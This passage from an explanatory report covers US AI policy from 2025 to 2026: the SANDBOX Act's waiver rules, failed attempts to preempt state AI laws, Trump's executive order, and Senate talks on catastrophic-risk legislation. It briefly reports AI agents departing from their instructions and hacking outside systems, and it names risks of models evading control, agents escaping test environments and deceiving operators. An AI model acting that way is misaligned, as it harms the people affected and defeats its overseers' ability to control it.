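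The waiver would run for two years, to October 2029. If the company keeps to the agreement, the FDA cannot penalize it for breaking the waived regulation. The company must warn the public on a website that the software is being tested and may not work as intended. It must send OSTP progress reports in November 2027, November 2028 and September 2029. If the software harms a patient, the company must notify OSTP and the FDA within 72 hours. That period starts with the incident rather than its discovery, so the company could miss the deadline before a hospital noticed that the software had failed to detect a stroke.

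An injured patient could still sue, because the bill preserves consumers' existing rights to seek actual damages or a court order. But the patient might find it harder to win. Plaintiffs often use the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, and the company could answer that the regulation did not apply to it. Prosecutors could still bring charges for any offense outside the waiver.

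The company must request a renewal by mid-September 2029. It could receive four two-year renewals, which would extend the waiver to October 2037. OSTP must grant each one unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is violating its agreement, and the FDA has no vote. The program would end 12 years after it started.

Some waivers could lead to permanent rule changes. Each year, soon after 1 May, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" recommending the repeal or amendment of rules that companies had safely done without. A joint resolution making those changes would leave committee automatically after ten legislative days, and the House could debate it for no more than two hours. Kraus reads this as a way to change rules by simple majority in both chambers. But the Senate provisions prevent a filibuster of the motion to take up the resolution without limiting debate on the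 resolution itself, so opponents might still be able to require 60 votes.

Federal waivers would not affect state law, so the Ohio company would still have to follow every state rule that applied to it. The bill calls only for OSTP to share information with states that run their own sandboxes, coordinate reviews with them and accept joint applications.

### Critics of the SANDBOX Act and Cruz's reply

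The bill's opponents objected most to the power it gives OSTP, a White House office that advises the president and does not regulate products. The consumer group Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* called the power to overrule any agency's refusal to grant a waiver "unprecedented." Tech Oversight's *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up* warned that the White House could overrule even independent agencies such as the FTC and use waivers to reward companies allied with Trump.

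The director could also apply for a waiver on OSTP's own initiative and, if it succeeded, open it to other companies. If the agency refused, the director would decide the appeal, as Kraus noted. Fixing outdated rules does not seem to require giving the director both roles. The bill lists several decisions that people can challenge in court, including an agency's decision and the renewal of a waiver, but not OSTP's approval of a waiver on appeal. Courts might still review that approval under general administrative law.

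The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer and environmental groups, objected that companies would write their own risk assessments and that agencies would not have to consult the people at risk. It also said ten years was far too long for a pilot project. Its charge that the bill is "a moratorium by another name" is misleading, since the bill leaves state law alone. Public Citizen also overstated the 90-day rule when it wrote that agency silence would "automatically" produce a waiver. OSTP would still decide whether to grant one, and the company would still need a signed agreement.

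The safety objection is stronger about what happens after approval. The bill lets OSTP revoke a waiver only if the company violates its agreement and fails to correct the violation, usually within 30 days. If the stroke software injured patients while its maker followed every term, OSTP would have no express power to stop it before the two years ended. The agreement could require the company to suspend the product after a serious injury, but the bill does not require such a term.

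The list of risks is narrow too. Agencies would weigh a waiver's benefits against dangers to health and safety, "tangible, physical harm" to property, and unfair or deceptive practices. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial losses would count only if they amounted to unfair or deceptive practices.

Cruz replied at the September hearing that a regulatory sandbox "is NOT a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else." He added that judges already apply consumer-protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI. His claim is right about statutes and private lawsuits but wrong about the waived rules, because the purpose of a waiver is to exempt a company from rules that bind its competitors.

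His supporters had a better argument, that regulators rarely revisit old rules. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cited a 2017 Deloitte survey finding that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. Rules that assume a human driver make little sense for a driverless truck, and a supervised trial could show what should replace them. But Kraus observed that self-driving vehicles arguably need new standards rather than none, and that the bill does not favor amending a rule over repealing it.

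Because the bill's waivers would not cover statutes, it could also disappoint some of its supporters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to interpret. An agency could waive its regulation on this, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles applicants to the reasons, and OSTP could not suspend the Act.

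The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* collects statements praising the framework or the bill from Meta, Microsoft, Dell, the Chamber and groups representing startups. Endorsements do not prove that companies wrote a bill, but Cruz had treated big companies' support for the AI Safety Institute bill as a warning sign. The danger of regulatory capture is arguably greater with the SANDBOX Act, because a waiver can give one company an advantage over its rivals.

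By June 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), a bill tracker. As committee chair, Cruz could have scheduled a markup. Opponents kept campaigning against the bill, and in September 2026 Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* described it as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The bill's text lends support to that description by requiring the yearly message to also list any rule the director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason." However, the fast-track vote seems to cover only rules that companies had safely done without.

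### The attempt to use the defense bill

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Schatz called the idea "a poison pill" the same day and promised to block it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Trump had made no direct public statement about the moratorium during the summer's negotiations, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but he now wrote that "we MUST have one Federal Standard."

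Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported that several Republican drafts were circulating on 20 November, one mirroring California's new AI law and another with only limited preemption. The California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Adopting its terms nationally would have let Republicans answer the complaint that they wanted to replace state rules with nothing.

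The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported that Cruz and Scalise promoted preemption language around the Capitol. Cruz was more reserved in public. Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* quoted him telling reporters, "The president is pressing forward," and "We'll see what happens." David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the late push. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

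In the defense bill, Republicans could have written a real federal standard, which they had been unable to do in the summer, but they needed Democratic votes to get it through the Senate. Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged Democrats to oppose any defense bill that contained a moratorium. Republican governors, including Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, remained hostile to a moratorium.

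The committees writing the bill did not want the provision either. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that outside measures go into the defense bill only when the "four corners" of the relevant committees agree, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member in each chamber. For AI, they would normally have included Cantwell, so one of the moratorium's main opponents effectively had a veto. Scalise conceded on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, and the House passed the bill without it the following week.

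### Trump's executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, says that a national framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. The order cannot forbid these laws itself, because executive orders direct federal agencies, and only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt state law.

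A president acting alone is limited to suing, attaching conditions to some grants and telling agencies to start proceedings. The order required the Attorney General to create a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. The order cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, saying it might force models to give false results.

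One of the government's theories in the lawsuits is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Government Technology that the government would probably lose on this ground when a law governs how companies operate within one state, and he doubted that it had standing to sue. He said AI companies would have better standing, and that it was "telling" that they had not brought such cases. Hall thought the real aim was to scare state legislators out of passing laws, which could work even if the government never won a case.

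The order's funding threat was harder to avoid than Cruz's, which a state could have escaped by declining new BEAD money. The order targeted the approximately $21 billion that states would have left in the program after paying for broadband networks. It directed the Commerce Department to deny this money to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." That qualification may matter a great deal, because Congress had already written the rules for spending the money. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute, which promotes broadband access, said he saw nothing in those rules that permits such a condition.

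Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on child-safety laws (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). But the order exempts those laws, along with state rules on data centers and on government use of AI, only from the proposal for federal legislation that Sacks and Kratsios were to prepare. The exemption does not limit the task force or the Commerce Department's list.

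Cruz publicly supported the order, but the White House credited Sacks, an adviser, as one of the order's key authors, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). Two days before the signing, Cruz wrote on X that those who disagreed with Trump's plan "would cede ground to China." He then stood beside Trump in the Oval Office and said the winner of the AI race would decide whose values govern the technology. In September, he had argued that executive orders "alone aren't sufficient," in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

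The order put him at odds with legislators in his own state. Texas had passed one of the country's broadest AI laws, which among other things bans tools designed to encourage self-harm or crime. In November, nine Republican and seven Democratic state senators, including Angela Paxton, had asked Cruz and Texas's other U.S. senator, John Cornyn, to defend the law against federal interference. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas stood to receive up to $3.3 billion from the broadband program. The order left the Commerce Department to decide whether the Texas law was onerous enough to put part of that money at risk.

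## The 2026 talks on catastrophic risk and the loss of the Senate majority

By 2026, overriding state AI laws would have meant overriding the country's main safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident and protects whistleblowers. Its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports took effect in January. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster called the audit requirement a first for a state.

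These laws are similar enough that a company could probably write one safety framework to satisfy all three. The deadlines differ and only Illinois requires audits, but these differences are much smaller than those in the patchwork Cruz complained of in 2025. Congress had passed nothing comparable, so a moratorium alone would now have removed binding rules on catastrophic risk and left only voluntary commitments. Supporters of preemption therefore had a stronger reason than before to offer a federal standard with it.

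House Republicans did so first with *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, dated 2 June. It paired a three-year override of state laws on AI development with audits of frontier developers. The draft defines acceptable protection against catastrophe relative to the expected benefits of frontier AI, so a developer could argue that a very useful model justifies some risk. It also has a section on auditing temporary fellows in federal agencies, a subject the Senate committee had added to the AI Safety Institute bill in 2024.

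By September Obernolte had a bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some safety advocates and some Democrats disliked the bill because of the preemption clause. Cruz also wanted to override state laws, but he worked on a separate Senate bill.

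### How Cruz came to negotiate

The Senate bill began with John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, Cruz's partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The two had moved a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it. Cruz joined the work as chair of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI testers work. Stan (2026) recalled in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz had scheduled a markup for before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation.

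Events in early September made the bill urgent. News outlets had reported that AI agents had departed from their instructions and hacked outside systems, and researchers were leaving the leading companies and issuing public warnings. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill the following week. On 14 September, AI stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

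Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." This was a real but narrow change from July 2024, when he had called such dangers theoretical. His post did not mention cyberattacks or AI systems escaping human control, although hacking by AI agents had caused much of the alarm in the month he posted it.

### The reported terms

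The negotiators published no text, and outsiders learned about the talks mostly from two Reuters stories that relied on unnamed Senate aides, lobbyists and others close to the negotiations. The first, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), described three main terms, all still under negotiation and limited to the most advanced models. Developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

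The second story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), explained how officials might enforce the duty. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable." A loose definition might let a company meet the duty by showing that it had followed its own safety plan, while a strict one could turn the secretary's requests into something close to a licensing process.

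Cruz had opposed even voluntary federal guidance in 2024, so the power to block releases was a large concession. The reported plan still differs from the prior approval he had criticized at his May 2025 hearing, because a developer could release its model unless the government stepped in. How much it differs would depend on whether officials had to persuade a judge before stopping a release, which the negotiators had left open. If they did, the power would resemble an ordinary court injunction. If the block took effect at once and the company then had to sue, the government could delay a product for months even with a weak case.

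The scope of the preemption was just as unsettled, and narrow preemption may achieve less than it seems to. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include help with biological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A federal law that displaced state rules only on weapons would leave the rest of SB 53 in force, so companies would still have to publish a framework and report incidents in California. To remove those requirements, the bill would have to cover the other risks too, and Democrats could then reasonably ask for federal protection against each of them.

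### The dispute over testing and the collapse of the talks

Many participants agreed that somebody should test the models. Klobuchar said the bill had to require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models." Maria Cantwell went further in posts on X, calling for mandatory testing by scientists at the national laboratories that would cover cyberattacks as well as weapons. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, took her posts as a sign of a "rocky road" ahead. Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not one of them, which was awkward because she was the senior Democrat on the committee that would have to mark up the bill.

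The laboratories have decades of experience with nuclear weapons and classified information, which the small testing center at the Commerce Department cannot match. But they belong to the Energy Department, which a different Senate committee oversees. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a competing bill to put a testing program in the Energy Department. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department, where the public could watch the work and it would not be "buried inside the national security apparatus." Thom Tillis wanted to start with the companies organizing a "Manhattan Project" on regulating themselves, after which Congress might write some of the results into law.

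Trump was another obstacle. His executive order of December 2025 had called for federal legislation, but he now dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that existing powers over the companies were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill that added new ones. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could "self-police." Thune kept working with Klobuchar but publicly questioned whether their bill would get "any traction." *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that, of the companies, OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks.

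Time was also short, because when the first Reuters story appeared, the House had one week of work left before the 3 November election and the Senate had three. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kennedy was promoting a smaller bill that would require a "kill switch" controlled by the companies.

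*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both acknowledged on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and added, "I'm frustrated by that." His explanation is plausible, because although he could have scheduled a markup anyway with a Republican majority on the committee, a bill without Democratic support would have failed on the floor. He had also given up the earlier date himself, before the election was so close.

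His committee moved faster on speech, and on 16 September it approved his bill against government pressure on speech. The bill addresses the fear of informal censorship he described in his 2024 letter about AI safety standards.

### The objection to Warner's bill

On the day the stalemate became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. The bill was so new that it had no number.

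Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes these terms and the debate.

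Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as he could and had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. He argued that safety had to come first because a failure there could leave Congress unable to deal with jobs, liability or national security. Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, argued for binding rules and asked whether companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited incidents that the companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

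Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was still working on his own bill. He thought Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges." He also said a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, and he warned again about competition with China.

His first complaint seems inconsistent with reports that the plan discussed in his own talks would have let the government block a model outright. Warner's bill, as Roll Call described it, gave the board 45 days to review each model but no express veto. The two approaches do differ in who would write the rules. Warner's board would have set binding standards in advance and presumably decided what satisfied them. Under a duty of care, Congress would state a general obligation and a court could decide whether a company had breached it.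 That protects companies from officials with a political agenda, which Cruz has feared since 2023. But judges would have to rule, perhaps within days, on whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. They would need testers to tell them, so Cruz's approach does not avoid the dispute over testing.

He had a fair point about state laws. A developer that suffered a serious incident could have faced a 30-day federal deadline, a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York. Three deadlines are only a nuisance for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the terms that Roll Call described would not have merged them. Congress could fix this by accepting one report for all purposes, without taking away any state's power to require it.

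Cruz also told the Senate that it should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner." A vote on an unnumbered bill with no hearing or markup would have been hasty, but the charge of secrecy applies at least as well to Cruz's own talks, which had produced no public text after weeks of negotiation. Warner probably did not expect to succeed, but his request forced a Republican to object in public. He promised afterwards to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

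At the White House that day, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed steps to take, and said it might "over time" make sense to turn those steps into law. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

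### The objection to Blackburn's bill

The next day Cruz blocked a request by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent. The bill would give everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. People could sue those who distributed unauthorized AI-made replicas of them, and platforms that knowingly hosted the replicas would also be liable. The bill makes some exceptions for protected speech. It would override future state laws on such replicas but keep existing ones, according to S&P Global, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act should survive. Blackburn had wanted that protection from Cruz in 2025, before their deal on the moratorium collapsed.

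Cruz argued that the bill was not ready. He asked whether it might cover satire like The Onion's, or the AI-made images and videos that Trump regularly shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's report. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and targeted scams that would plainly be illegal offline. She called it a set of "clear guardrails" for creators in Tennessee and elsewhere. Cruz told her he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object."

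Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and cosponsor, said the bill had been through hearings, technical review and markup, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." The Judiciary Committee had approved it by voice vote in June with Cruz's support, so he could not fairly call it hasty. But ArcaMax reported that he, two other Republicans and a Democrat had raised free-speech concerns at the time, so his objection in September was not new.

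The concern is reasonable. ArcaMax put the penalty for platforms at up to $750,000 per copy of an unauthorized work, so a platform that could not tell whether a video was satire would have a strong reason to delete it. Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act had raised a similar concern about its 48-hour removal rule, and Cruz had accepted that risk for intimate images. The NO FAKES Act covers a much wider category because it includes political figures whom people have good reason to imitate and mock.

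Cruz may also have had strategic reasons to object. Over the summer, senators had discussed a package combining the NO FAKES Act with preemption and children's online safety. Raw Story reported that Cruz failed to help broker it and undercut Blackburn by telling Trump in the Oval Office that it had no realistic path through the Senate. Passing her bill alone would have removed one of the things he could offer in exchange for preemption. Nothing he said in public shows that this was his motive, and his stated reasons are enough to explain the objection.

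### After the November election

Democrats won the Senate in November, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship and his control of the agenda when the new Congress meets in January 2027. He keeps his seat and can still object to unanimous consent, as he did twice in two days that autumn. Democrats will also need Republican votes to reach 60 on most bills, so he can still bargain over preemption.

Cantwell is in line to take the chair back. On 7 October she had published a six-point framework for AI safety. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described it as a possible guide to what she would do as chair. Under the framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including safeguards against loss of control and against agents escaping the environments where developers test them. Government and outside testers would examine the models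 continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

The framework also proposes a way to settle the testing dispute. A committee aide suggested that national-security experts could test whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell left the penalties open, and the aide said they could be civil or criminal. Her framework is much stricter than the AI Safety Institute bill that Cruz helped stop, although she had cosponsored a new version of that bill earlier in 2026.

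Cantwell has not ruled out preemption. She has said she objects to overriding state laws when the federal standard is too weak, so she and Cruz could reach a deal if he accepts binding standards and outside testing. Such a bill could include the independent judges he asked for, for example to review an order to hold back a model.

The lame-duck session had produced no consensus bill by late November. Faisal (2026) blamed committees competing for control of the subject in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. The argument over the national laboratories had shown that this was part of the problem, but the senators also disagreed about how much power to give the federal government and how much to leave to the states. John Hickenlooper wrote to the candidates for majority leader on 19 November, asking them to put AI safety on the agenda for their first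 day.

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline of their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Some House plans would let states keep laws stronger than the federal standard. Under such a rule, Illinois could keep requiring annual audits, and companies would still face different obligations in different states, which Cruz has been trying to prevent since 2025.
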